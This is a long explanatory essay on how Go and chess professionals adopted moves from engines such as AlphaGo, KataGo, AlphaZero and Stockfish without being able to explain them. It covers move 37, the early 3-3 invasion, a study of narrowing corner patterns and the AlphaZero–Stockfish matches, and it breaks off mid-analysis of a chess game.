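# Human players adopting superhuman game-engine moves they cannot explain

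## What does a game engine tell a player, and what does it leave out?

An engine is a computer program that plays a board game such as Go or chess and recommends moves. Engines now play both games far better than any human. DeepMind built two of the best known: AlphaGo, which beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and shocked expert onlookers with its 37th move in the second game, and AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi a year later. KataGo, a Go engine, and Stockfish, a chess engine, are now free to download. Professionals have adopted many moves from engines, including some that their own teachers would have called mistakes. An engine gives numbers for its moves but no reasons, so a player who adopts a move may be unable to explain why it is good.

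In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it, along with any stones connected to it, by filling every empty crossing next to them. At the end, each player scores one point for every crossing they occupy or surround, and the higher total wins (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo). Black has the advantage of moving first, so White gets compensating points called komi, typically 7.5, with the half point ruling out a draw. A clearly weaker player takes Black and begins with handicap stones, which are in effect free moves. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Frank Lantz interviewed in 2026, puts a two-stone handicap at roughly 18 points. Games usually begin in the corners, and over the centuries players worked out sequences there, called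 joseki, that seemed fair to both sides.

The aim in chess is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that it cannot escape, but many games end in a draw. The usual ways of starting a game are called openings and have names, such as the Sicilian Defence. In opening preparation, a strong player studies and memorises lines of play before a game, nowadays with an engine. Professional Go players in China, Japan and Korea hold a rank from a national association, from 1 dan to 9 dan. Chess has no professional licence, so a professional is anyone who makes a living from the game. The best chess players hold the title of grandmaster.

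### How an engine reaches a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can search every possible sequence of moves in a game that large. AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. Training adjusts their internal numbers, called weights, little by little until the outputs fit the data.

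AlphaGo's policy network assigns every legal move a prior, a probability that the move is worth examining. DeepMind trained it to predict the human player's next move in 30 million positions from an internet Go server, and it was right 57 per cent of the time. The team also had a stronger version that had improved through self-play, but the search worked better with the one that imitated humans, presumably because people spread their choices over a wider range of promising moves. So AlphaGo learned which moves to propose from human games, while AlphaZero and KataGo started from random play and learned only from games against themselves.

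The value network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of who will win. AlphaGo's value network learned from another 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game and paired only with that game's result. AlphaGo also played positions out to the end at high speed and combined those results with the network's estimate, a step that AlphaZero dropped. In the later engines, a single network both suggests moves and estimates the winner.

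Search ties the two together through hundreds or thousands of playouts. In each playout the engine starts from the current position, follows a line of moves down the tree it has built so far, adds one new position at the end, gets a value for it from the network, and carries that value back to every move along the line. At each step it follows the move with the highest sum of two quantities. In KataGo, as Wu gives it, the sum is:

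$$V(c) + 1.1 \times P(c) \times \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N(c)}$$

V(c) is the average value of the positions the search has found beyond move c. P(c) is the move's prior, N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through it, and N_all is the total for all candidate moves. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which grows with the prior and shrinks as the move receives more playouts.

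This example applies the rule to three hypothetical moves after 100 playouts, with values from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

| Move | Prior | Playouts | Average value | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.127 | 0.187 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.292 |

Move C gets the next playout because the few lines examined so far turned out well, despite its low prior. Suppose this playout finds a strong reply and returns −0.40. C's average drops to 0.10 and its bonus to about 0.08, so their sum falls to 0.18 and A again has the highest sum. If the lines after C had kept turning out well, C would have kept getting playouts and ended up with more than A. AlphaGo played the move with the most playouts at the end of its search. A move with a very low prior may never get a playout, so its absence from the list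 of candidates means very little.

The engine ranks a move first because the network's evaluations of many positions kept that move's average high. Nobody can identify a step in this procedure that supplies a reason for the move. Morse, talking to Lantz about KataGo, said that people know the mathematics but not what the weights are doing.

Older chess engines made it a little easier to see why they preferred a move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the Stockfish of the time, which scored a position by adding up handwritten features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight. It chose moves by minimax, which assumes that each side always picks its best move. Under minimax, a move's score is the score of one position at the end of one line, so a player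 could look at that position and see which features had raised the total. AlphaZero averages over everything it has examined below a move, so there is no single position to look at.

Chess engines have dropped handwritten features too. The Stockfish project added a neural network evaluation in August 2020, at first alongside the handwritten one, which it removed in Stockfish 16.1 in 2024. The engine still searches deeply. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can search more than 500 million positions a second, and the neural network scores the position at the end of each line.

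### What appears on the screen

KataGo's documentation includes a sample of the engine's raw output for the opening of a handicap game, after a search of 500 playouts. The first move listed received 495 of them. It has a prior of 89 per cent, a win rate of 86.7 per cent, a lead of 8.2 points and a likely continuation of eleven moves, including the move itself. Three other candidates received four playouts between them and have win rates of about 94 per cent. The user can set which side the figures describe, and here they seem to describe Black's position although White is to move, so the three moves are almost certainly worse for White than the first. With only one or two playouts each, their figures are also hardly more than the network's estimates without search. Most players see this output as coloured marks on a board, and viewers of a broadcast often see only a bar that fills with black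 or white.

The win rate estimates a side's chance of winning, from 0 to 100 per cent, based on games between copies of the engine. The Stockfish project sets its scale so that an evaluation of +1.0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong engine, and it warns that a side with a negative evaluation could still win against a weak opponent. A formula from the chess site Lichess, quoted by a user in the forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, converts the same +1.0 to about 59 per cent. Neither figure measures how hard the position will be for a particular human to play.

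KataGo estimates the final margin in points as well as the win rate. Go players already count points, and Morse thinks this estimate made KataGo more useful for study than any earlier engine. But the estimate's meaning depends on how "points" is defined. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, David Wu, KataGo's creator, described a player who is behind and can choose either a quiet move that loses by 4 points for sure or a wild one that loses by 20 on average but occasionally wins. An engine trained to win chooses the wild move. Its average final margin is then −20, although 4 extra points would have made the game even, and a 4-point slip a few moves earlier would look like a 20-point blunder. Wu proposed reporting the number of points that would make the game even, and the documentation now defines the lead that way.

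KataGo can also draw a map of which side will probably own each point of the board, which is the closest thing on the screen to a reason. Wu added the map to speed up training. He argues that a network trained only on wins and losses gets no direct signal about which part of the board lost it the game. A player who sees a win rate drop by eight percentage points has much the same problem. The map shows where the player lost territory, but the player still has to work out why.

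Chess engines normally output no words, but people talk about them as if they did. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, counted 158 instances of "the engine says" or "the computer says" in 271 hours of chess commentary. Even the labels "blunder" and "brilliant" come from websites, which add them to Stockfish's numbers.

### What would count as a reason

Players use the word "explanation" for at least three things, and an engine's output resembles two of them.

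A forced line is a sequence in which the opponent can do nothing to change the result. Examples include checkmate in five moves and a ladder in Go, where one player repeatedly threatens to capture stones that cannot escape. Anyone with patience can verify such a line by trying every reply. An engine's continuation looks like a forced line but seldom is one. The eleven moves in KataGo's sample stop with most of the board still empty. Stockfish discards more than 90 per cent of the moves at high depths, and sometimes misses short checkmates as a result. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) checks KataGo's answers to a certain class of Go endgame puzzles against a solver that computes perfect play. Outside such special cases, there is nothing to check the engine's answers against.

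Somebody has to judge the position at the end of the line, and Morse thinks people fall short at this. He thinks Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, reads sequences at least as well as KataGo. But Shin may read two lines to quite different positions, one a win by 7 points and the other by 9, and have no reliable way to tell which wins by more.

The win rate resembles a statistic. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess against itself, and KataGo's main run used 4.2 million games of self-play. The value output summarizes how similar positions turned out in those games. A chess player in the 1990s who found in a database that White had scored well with a move had the same type of evidence, though much weaker. A high win rate is a good reason to believe that a move is strong, but it doesn't help the player choose the next one.

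A general principle would let a player find the same kind of move in new positions. For example, Go players keep their distance from a strong enemy wall because stones placed near it gain little and may be attacked. Chess players put rooks on files that no pawn blocks. Both rules have exceptions, and a player who understands the rules has a fair idea of when they fail.

A move is unexplained if the player can give no reason that would have led them to it without the engine. The player has only the engine's statistic to support the move, with no principle and usually no forced line. The definition includes "without the engine" because a strong player can make up a reason for nearly any move after learning that it is right.

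Long before engines existed, people played moves they could not explain. One commentator in Anicker's collection says of some weak dark squares that he cannot explain the trouble, but they are ugly to look at. But he saw the ugliness unaided and will presumably see it in the next game. A feeling that carries over to new positions can guide play as a principle would, even if nobody can put it into words, so a move based on one does not count as unexplained here.

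### Copying, memorising and absorbing

A player who copies takes the move from the engine during the game. Tournaments forbid this, and Morse complains that it is widespread online. After losing to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a human and a computer play as a team, and consulting the machine is allowed. A player who adds no judgement of their own is showing deference, which means acting on a recommendation because of its source, without an independent reason for it. One practical advantage of copying is that the engine is still available for the next move.

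Players memorise engine moves at home but must play without the engine. A recommended move is worth the engine's evaluation only if the player follows it with the right moves, and a player can memorise only a limited number of these. Anicker reports that chess players often understand their own computer preparation poorly and make mistakes soon after the opponent leaves the expected line.

A player who understands the idea behind a move can use it in unfamiliar positions and avoid it when the surrounding position doesn't suit it. The move looks the same when played by someone who has only memorised it. The difference shows only when the opponent answers unexpectedly or a similar chance arises in a position the player never studied. The line between memorising and understanding is not perfectly clear, however. Morse's impression of current Go openings is that players still memorise, but more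 often a principle of how engines treat an opening than an exact sequence.

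## How did AlphaGo's strange moves become normal moves in Go?

Most professionals expected Lee Sedol to beat AlphaGo when they played in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo had beaten one professional, the three-time European champion Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, Lee reviewed those games, found some of the moves timid, and wondered only whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1, and within a few years professionals were regularly playing moves their teachers had told them to avoid.

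### Move 37

Go players number the lines of the board from the edge. Stones on the third line hold territory along the side. Stones on the fourth line hold it less securely but have more influence, or effect on the open board around them. DeepMind's spring 2017 article *Innovations of AlphaGo* quotes a saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third territory, and the second only defeat.

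To play a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. The target is usually a stone on the third line, so the attacker builds influence along the fourth line while the defender takes territory along the third. In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth. A defender who pushes along underneath such a stone gets territory one line wider than usual, which players traditionally considered too much to give away. One professional, in a text on Google Arts & Culture, calls the move contrary to all conventional teaching and says that no experienced human would have played it.

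The commentators first thought that someone had entered move 37 wrongly. A user in the LessWrong thread *What was so great about move 37* describes how the commentators then failed to understand the move, called it bad, and finally accepted it with surprise. The user adds that commentators' judgments normally go unchallenged because no stronger player is present. This time AlphaGo was stronger, and viewers learned a lot about how experts change their minds but almost nothing about why the move was good.

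After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The figure came from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned to predict human moves. The search rarely reaches a move to which the network gives so low a probability, or prior. Under KataGo's rule, an unexamined move with a prior of 1 per cent gets an exploration bonus of 0.1 once the other moves have had about 80 playouts. With a prior of 0.01 per cent, it gets the same bonus only after the other moves have had more than 800,000. AlphaGo's rule had a different constant, so only the rough size of this gap applies to it. AlphaGo presumably found move 37 through a very large search, despite the low prior.

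Kierulf (2016) partly explained move 37 in *AlphaGo Don't Care* on the day of the game. At move 15 AlphaGo had threatened to cut White's stones apart, much earlier than people usually make that threat, and at move 29 it added another stone. Move 37 made these earlier stones work together, and AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory there. Go Magic adds that move 37 linked distant parts of the board and helped several weak groups at once.

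In *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. AlphaGo's search averaged over many lines of play, and a stone that helps in most of them will usually look well placed in the one that gets played, so its position does not show that AlphaGo had foreseen this. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records a more ordinary explanation of the defeat, given at the time by the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, that Lee had played safe and then made mistakes once his two hours had run out.

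Later engines support the move itself. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) published an analysis by KataGo, which would make one exchange elsewhere first and then play the same shoulder hit. Since KataGo never trained on human games, the move is unlikely to be a quirk of AlphaGo's training.

### Move 78

Lee's own famous move came in the fourth game, on 13 March. AlphaGo, playing Black, was ahead by about ten points when Lee wedged a white stone between black ones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, its play got worse, and it resigned after 180 moves. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play Lee's move, the same as for move 37.

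On the day, the American professional Michael Redmond called Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 brilliant. The Chinese champion Gu Li reportedly called it divine, but two other commentators could find no way to make it work if Black answered correctly, according to a post in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a thread started by the user apetresc in 2016. By the next day, Redmond had reviewed the game again and agreed with them, according to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016). Go Magic confirms this with later engines, which still give Black a comfortable lead after the wedge.

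The two moves had the same tiny probability, but move 37 was sound, while Lee's move won only because AlphaGo answered it wrongly. The estimate measures how surprising a move is, not how good it is. People found the flaw in Lee's move within a day, without an engine, because they had a concrete line to check. Nobody could confirm or refute move 37 that way, since its value depended on a judgement about the whole board.

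### Moves that seemed to give points away

The match made professionals curious, but it didn't persuade most of them to play like AlphaGo. The Korean commentator Song Taegon said after game 4 that people had begun to rethink moves they used to consider bad. But many professionals thought Lee had lost mainly because he misjudged his opponent and abandoned his usual style, according to 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo*, a 2017 essay by a Go player.

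One reason for the doubt was that AlphaGo's moves often looked slack, meaning they gained less than an obvious alternative. Professionals had criticised the soft play of the version that beat Fan Hui as a sign of weakness. In the endgame, AlphaGo sometimes gave up points that any professional would have kept, and a few spectators suspected that someone was deliberately making the games look close.

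AlphaGo gave up points because it maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. Suppose Black leads by 10 points. One move gains 3 more but leaves a fight that Black loses one time in fifty. Another gives up 4 points but ends the fight and guarantees the win. AlphaGo plays the second move because its chance of winning is 100 per cent rather than 98. A player who counts points sees a 7-point mistake. Late in a won game, all sensible moves have almost the same win rate, so AlphaGo could also lose points for no benefit.

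Players could understand this without access to AlphaGo's weights because DeepMind had published the goal of its training. The explanation also makes clear when to avoid copying such a move, since giving up points for safety makes sense only for the side that is ahead. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that Fan Hui, who spoke for DeepMind at the European Go Congress in July 2016, called AlphaGo a perfect teacher and its play an example of the saying "Greed can't win". The saying fits the endgame moves quite well but doesn't explain a shoulder hit on the fifth line.

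The 361points essay ended its discussion of slack moves with a guess that an engine would look more human if it were designed to put winning first and the margin second. Two years later, KataGo's score estimate made something close to this possible.

DeepMind also tried to explain AlphaGo's other moves. In September 2016 it published long commentaries by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang on the five games against Lee and on three that AlphaGo had played against itself, including the engine's own assessments during play. Garlock (2016) welcomed them in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* as a chance to see the games afresh. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan has to assure the reader that White's 20th move in one of the self-play games is not a misprint. With the engine's assessments, the three strong professionals could say a lot about how such moves affected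 the rest of the game, but none of them would have proposed the moves themselves.

### Sixty wins online

At the end of December 2016, a stronger version of AlphaGo began playing on Asian Go servers under the names Magister and Master. By early January it had beaten top professionals from China, Korea and Japan 60 times without a loss, mostly in games with about 30 seconds a move.

Few people still doubted AlphaGo's strength after this. Players could blame the short time limit, but professionals estimated that fast play lost them only 2 to 4 points a game, according to 361points, and most of these games were decided in the first 50 moves. A player who loses to an opponent of similar strength can normally work out afterwards what went wrong. But AlphaGo seemed to get ahead with simple or even ugly moves, and the losers often could not find their mistake. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player,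 had said a year earlier that he would not lose to AlphaGo. After losing to Master, he said humans had explored very little of the depth of Go.

So professionals had strong evidence that AlphaGo's openings were better than theirs, but little idea why. A *Nature* editorial had predicted something like this in January 2016, describing such machines as oracles that people would have to take on faith. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, rejects the prediction after studying 837 posts from an online Go forum. He notes that the Korean Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan rank only after it had beaten Lee and professionals had analysed its games at length. He is right that players asked for evidence before they accepted AlphaGo, but that evidence was mostly about how strong AlphaGo was, not why its moves worked. A player who adopts a move because AlphaGo won sixty games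 has an excellent reason to think the move is good, but is still deferring to AlphaGo.

The new moves in these games included larger corner enclosures than human players preferred, many more shoulder hits, and rows of stones on the second line. In one game that DeepMind describes, AlphaGo crawled along the second line with six stones for only 4 points of territory, because this kept White's stones apart. It then reduced White's influence from both sides and won. The most famous of the moves that spread was an invasion of the corner.

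### The invasion at the 3-3 point

Players often claim a corner by placing a stone on the 4-4 point, where the fourth lines from the two edges cross. An opponent can then play at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner, and take the corner territory at once. In exchange, the owner of the first stone gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

The 3-3 invasion was old, and players knew the standard continuation by heart. Textbooks advised against playing it early, because the invader's few points in the corner seemed worth less than the opponent's wall, which had a whole empty board to influence. Master invaded very early anyway, against a lone 4-4 stone.

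According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's innovation was to leave out the last exchanges of the textbook sequence, which make the invader's corner completely safe but strengthen the defender's wall. Without them, the corner is slightly less secure, but the invader can still protect it by escaping along the side or finishing the old sequence later. The defender can block only one of these at a time, so the invader is free to play elsewhere. The defender's wall then gives only moderate influence.

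This explanation uses only ideas that Go players knew before 2016, and in principle someone could have reasoned from them to the early invasion. But it does not establish whether the corner is worth more than the weaker wall, and generations of professionals had looked at a similar trade and decided that it was not. DeepMind itself concedes that influence cannot be measured exactly. The new valuation came from AlphaGo's value network, and players took it on trust.

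Professionals adopted the early invasion quickly. By May 2017 at least one had tried it in an official game, and Kim Jiseok, one of the best players in Korea, had won with another line copied from AlphaGo. That line was a variation of the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated family of joseki, in which AlphaGo lets the opponent build a powerful wall and then attacks it. A few years later the early invasion was so ordinary that a professional annotating one of KataGo's games against itself was a bit surprised that the engine had played elsewhere first.

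Move 37 never became a pattern in the same way, probably because it depended on the rest of the board. It would be a different move without the stones from moves 15 and 29. A corner with a single stone on the 4-4 point, however, appears in many games and looks nearly the same each time, so a player who has memorised the invasion has many chances to use it.

### From published games to an engine at home

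In May 2017 Ke Jie played three long games against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China. He began the first with a stone on the 3-3 point of an empty corner. Opening there was as unfashionable as invading there, and Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) describes it as a favourite of AlphaGo's. Ke lost all three games, but this is little evidence about the opening, because by then no human was likely to beat AlphaGo with any opening. Five top Chinese professionals also lost to it, even though they were allowed to discuss their moves and try out variations on a board.

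DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition and released 50 games that the engine had played against itself. Shi Yue, a former world champion, said they looked the way he imagined games from far in the future. Gu Li thought players could learn many things from them. DeepMind also announced a teaching tool that would show AlphaGo's analysis of positions, with Ke Jie as its first collaborator.

A published game shows only one reply to each move, which seriously limits what players can learn from it. A player who wonders why AlphaGo did not answer an invasion in a more natural way may find no explanation in the 50 games, because neither side tried it. After the last game against Lee, Redmond had said that AlphaGo could be a huge study tool once professionals could play against it at home. They never could, because DeepMind released neither the program nor the weights of its networks.

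Leela, by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, was first released publicly as a neural-network engine in February 2017, according to *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats this release as the first opportunity for professionals to learn from such a program directly. Later that year DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go without any human games and beat the Master version of AlphaGo in 89 games out of 100. Pascutto wanted to reproduce it. In October 2017 he calculated that a move of self-play took about 9.3 seconds on ordinary hardware, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepMind. By his estimate, matching DeepMind's 29 million games on his own would take about 1,700 years, so he asked for volunteers to help.

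The result was Leela Zero, which people all over the world trained on their own computers. It had played more than 21 million games against itself by the time the project closed in February 2021. Wu reported in 2019 that KataGo, a newer engine, needed far less computing power. Players could now enter any position, try the reply that puzzled them, and watch the win rate change. Minocher notes that Redmond used Leela Zero to check his commentaries on AlphaGo's games. Minocher also cites a comparison of professionals in which only those with access to engines improved their play.

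### What happened to the corners

Choi and colleagues measured how much this changed professional openings. They analyzed about 15 million moves from 69,996 professional games played by 1,714 players between 2003 and 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and focused on the first corner where fighting broke out, because stones already on the board affect play in later corners. They identified 80,952 such patterns in 52,507 of the games and compared the years before and after Leela's release in February 2017.

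The five most popular patterns of the earlier period quickly fell out of use. Four of the five most popular patterns of the later period had been rare before. The most popular of these rose from practically zero to as much as 18.7 per cent of all patterns played.

Choice also narrowed, which the study shows with two measures borrowed from economics. The four-pattern concentration ratio is the combined share of the four most common patterns. It had stayed between about 8 and 13 per cent for fifteen years and then climbed to 37. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of all the shares:

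$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here s_i is the share of pattern i, written as a fraction. The index equals 1 if everybody plays the same pattern, and 1 divided by n if n patterns are equally common. It rose from around 0.005 to around 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. But squaring gives the largest shares most of the weight, so one very popular pattern could account for most of the new figure. A pattern with an 18.7 per cent share contributes 0.035 by itself.

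Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparison group. Every professional lived through AlphaGo's arrival, so their argument relies on the stability of play before it, which is fairly convincing. Fashions came and went for fifteen years without concentrating play like this, so the change needs a new cause, and engines are the obvious one.

It is harder to say which part of the engines' arrival caused the change. Leela came out a month after Master's sixty wins and three months before DeepMind released its self-play games. Yearly figures can't show whether a professional studied with an engine, copied a game record, or copied a rival who had done either.

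The definition of a pattern may also skew the results a little. Choi and colleagues dropped sequences in which the players did not alternate within the corner. When AlphaGo invaded at the 3-3 point, it stopped early and played elsewhere, after which one player may well make two moves in a row in that corner. The count could therefore miss some of the most typical engine openings. The study's check with ten moves instead of eight wouldn't solve this.

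Choi and colleagues also report that the new patterns are fairer to both sides, because the estimated chance of winning changes less during them than during the old ones. An engine makes those estimates, so the finding mostly confirms that players were following engines. It is good evidence of better play only as far as one trusts the engine, though AlphaGo's 60 straight online wins against professionals are a good reason to trust engines in Go.

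### Did the best players understand more?

The strongest players changed the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 per cent of all patterns started by players in the top tenth of the world ranking, and 52.6 per cent of those started by players in the bottom tenth. In 2003, the shares were 4.02 and 2.48 per cent. Choi and colleagues think the strongest players changed more because engine recommendations come without explanations. They think a player needs great skill to see what a recommended move means and how to continue after it, so the best professionals benefit more from the advice.

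That may be true, but other explanations fit the figures at least as well. The ten patterns' share rose by 50 percentage points in the weaker group and 63 in the stronger group, so understanding may add something, but players without top-level skill made most of the same shift. The two groups also gave up the old favourite pattern to nearly the same extent, and differ mainly in how uniformly they replaced it.

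Uniform openings are weak evidence of understanding, because anyone can memorise eight moves. Players who simply copied the engine's first choice would produce very concentrated openings as a group. Players who understood why a sequence worked would, if anything, vary more, because they would know when a different one was just as good. A weaker professional who remembers seven moves correctly and gets the eighth wrong has played a different pattern by the study's definition, so lower concentration among weaker professionals could reflect memory or preparation time rather than understanding.

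Top players probably also have more time to study with engines, and they often play one another, which spreads a new line faster. Choi and colleagues examined the opponent's strength separately, but either player's strength is linked to the hours spent at an engine. Their data on thinking time also point towards preparation. After 2017 professionals spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later parts of the game, where they could no longer rely on what they had studied. Playing the standard patterns quickly could, however, reflect either understanding or memorisation.

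The share of games in which a pattern occurs doesn't measure whether top players understand the new sequences better than weaker professionals do. A better test would be to compare their results when the opponent leaves the pattern. If top players do understand the sequences better, their advantage should grow in those games by more than their general superiority would predict.

Before the match with Lee, some players on the forum that Minocher studied had hoped that AlphaGo would reveal new depth in Go without settling on one best way to play. One pointed to chess, where the two best engines of the time had very different styles. Go engines did reveal moves that nobody had considered, but professionals then mostly picked the same few. Some of the lost variety was probably worth losing, since it included sequences that were bad for one side. But professionals who once chose a joseki to suit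 their style now see engine evaluations that make the choice look like a mistake.

In *8 years later*, a piece for Google's blog, Lee (2024) writes that students can learn far more by studying AI games. He had retired from professional play three years after the match, and Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* quotes him asking a less cheerful question: "What is the role of a pro in a game with a predetermined answer?"

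## How did chess players take up AlphaZero's ideas?

When Go professionals first faced a superhuman engine in 2016, chess players had already had theirs for about a decade. The University of Oslo's *AlphaZero the new chess king* (2019) reports that the chess computer Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5–0.5 in 2005, and that Deep Fritz, a program for an ordinary PC, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006. So chess players already knew that a computer could beat them when DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. They were surprised that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the engine many of them trained with, and that it often did so by giving away pawns.

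### Preparation before AlphaZero

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) wrote that a $50 program could crush most grandmasters. Children could now practise against a top-level opponent at home, and he thought they were growing up almost free of dogma, judging a move by whether it worked, however ugly it looked. Judit Polgár, one of the world's best players until she retired, told *The New Atlantis* that by the early 2000s anyone who prepared without an engine was falling behind. She struggled with this because the engine's analysis often showed that her creative ideas were not good.

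Players put most of their work into openings. Experts already played the first 15 moves or so from memory in the mid-2000s, according to *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, and The New Atlantis gives a similar figure for top grandmasters in 2019. Players changed how they chose the moves they memorised by using engines to test old lines, and many positions that both sides had considered playable turned out to be lost for one of them.

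Real Life's *Computer Moves* reports that players used the phrase "a computer move" both for far-sighted, counterintuitive moves and for tedious or oppressively safe ones. A player could often find the reason for a far-sighted move by playing through the single line on which an older engine based its score.

Safe engine moves had more effect on playing style. Engines kept finding the one move that saved a position everybody had thought lost, and the London Review of Books argues that this made professionals harder to beat and more sceptical of daring sacrifices. It quotes Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013, saying that such engines "are really good tactically and they can't play chess".

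### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind reported two main matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish. The journal *Science* published the larger one in December 2018.

| | Announced in 2017 | Published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Points | 64–36 | 574.5–425.5 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute for each move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
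| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |

Silver and colleagues reported that 25 of AlphaZero's 28 wins in the first match came with White, who moves first. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, did not think the result meant much. He objected to the fixed minute per move, in comments printed in full in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, because his team had worked hard to make Stockfish recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them. He also objected that the version was a year old and ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, with far too little hash memory, where an engine stores positions it has already examined. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura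 complained that AlphaZero had run on something like a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had run on something like his laptop.

The second match answered most of these objections. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that Stockfish had the same number of processor cores as in the computer world championship and managed its own time. AlphaZero still had specialised chips, which are hard to compare with ordinary processors. But *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. A newer version of Stockfish did no better. With a strong opening book (a stored collection of good opening moves), Stockfish won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black, but still lost the match.

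Romstad was right that the setup mattered, or at least the results are consistent with it. The chess rating system converts a player's share of the points, s, into a rating difference:

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

AlphaZero's 64 per cent score in the first match corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points, and its 57.45 per cent in the second to about 52. Part of the drop may be due to longer thinking time, which makes top engines draw more often, rather than to Stockfish's settings. AlphaZero was clearly stronger than Stockfish, but by less than the first headlines suggested.

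### What players saw in the games

Peter Heine Nielsen, who led Carlsen's team of analysts, recalls in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019) that players read every detail of the 2017 paper but had only ten complete games to study. The paper reported that AlphaZero, playing White, had won 27 of 50 games against one of Carlsen's main openings, but it gave only the first seven moves. Nielsen compared the announcement to a spaceship that lands in London, looks at the tourist attractions and leaves. Carlsen's team kept preparing with Stockfish because it had nothing else to use.

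DeepMind released about 200 more games in December 2018. A month later the English players Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan published *Game Changer* (2019), a book based on a much larger collection. It organised AlphaZero's play into themes, three of which caught on.

One theme is advancing the rook's pawn, which starts in front of the rook at the edge of the board. Early in most games, a player castles, moving the king toward a corner behind a row of pawns. AlphaZero often pushed its rook's pawn until it stood beside the enemy king's pawns, on the square h6 if AlphaZero had White. From h6 the pawn attacks g7, the square in front of the king. This stops the king from moving to g7 and may allow White to give checkmate there. The pawn has this effect for as long as it stays on h6.

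AlphaZero also sacrificed material to keep its pieces active for a long time. Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Players have always given up points for an attack they could calculate, but AlphaZero gave them up and then slowly improved its position. According to Nielsen, most experts would have called this impossible against Stockfish before they saw it.

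The sacrifices often also served to leave the opponent's pieces with nowhere useful to go. Older engines counted the moves available to each piece too. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, told Sadler and Regan that those engines had to give such features little weight because they applied them in every position, even where the features didn't matter. AlphaZero's network could weight them heavily in some positions and very lightly in others.

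### A queen in the corner

All three ideas appear in a 2017 game that Sadler and Regan call "Risky rooks". AlphaZero, playing White, is two pawns behind after 45 moves but has a pawn on h6. Black's king is on g8, and Black's queen has just retreated beside it to h8, the corner square. Sadler's own engines also choose this retreat, even after six hours of analysis.

White first attacks an undefended rook with the queen, and Black puts a knight in the way. White takes the knight with a rook, and a black pawn takes that rook, so White has given up a rook (5 points) for a knight (3 points). White's queen then moves across the board and attacks the same rook again. While Black defends it, White's other rook moves to f6.

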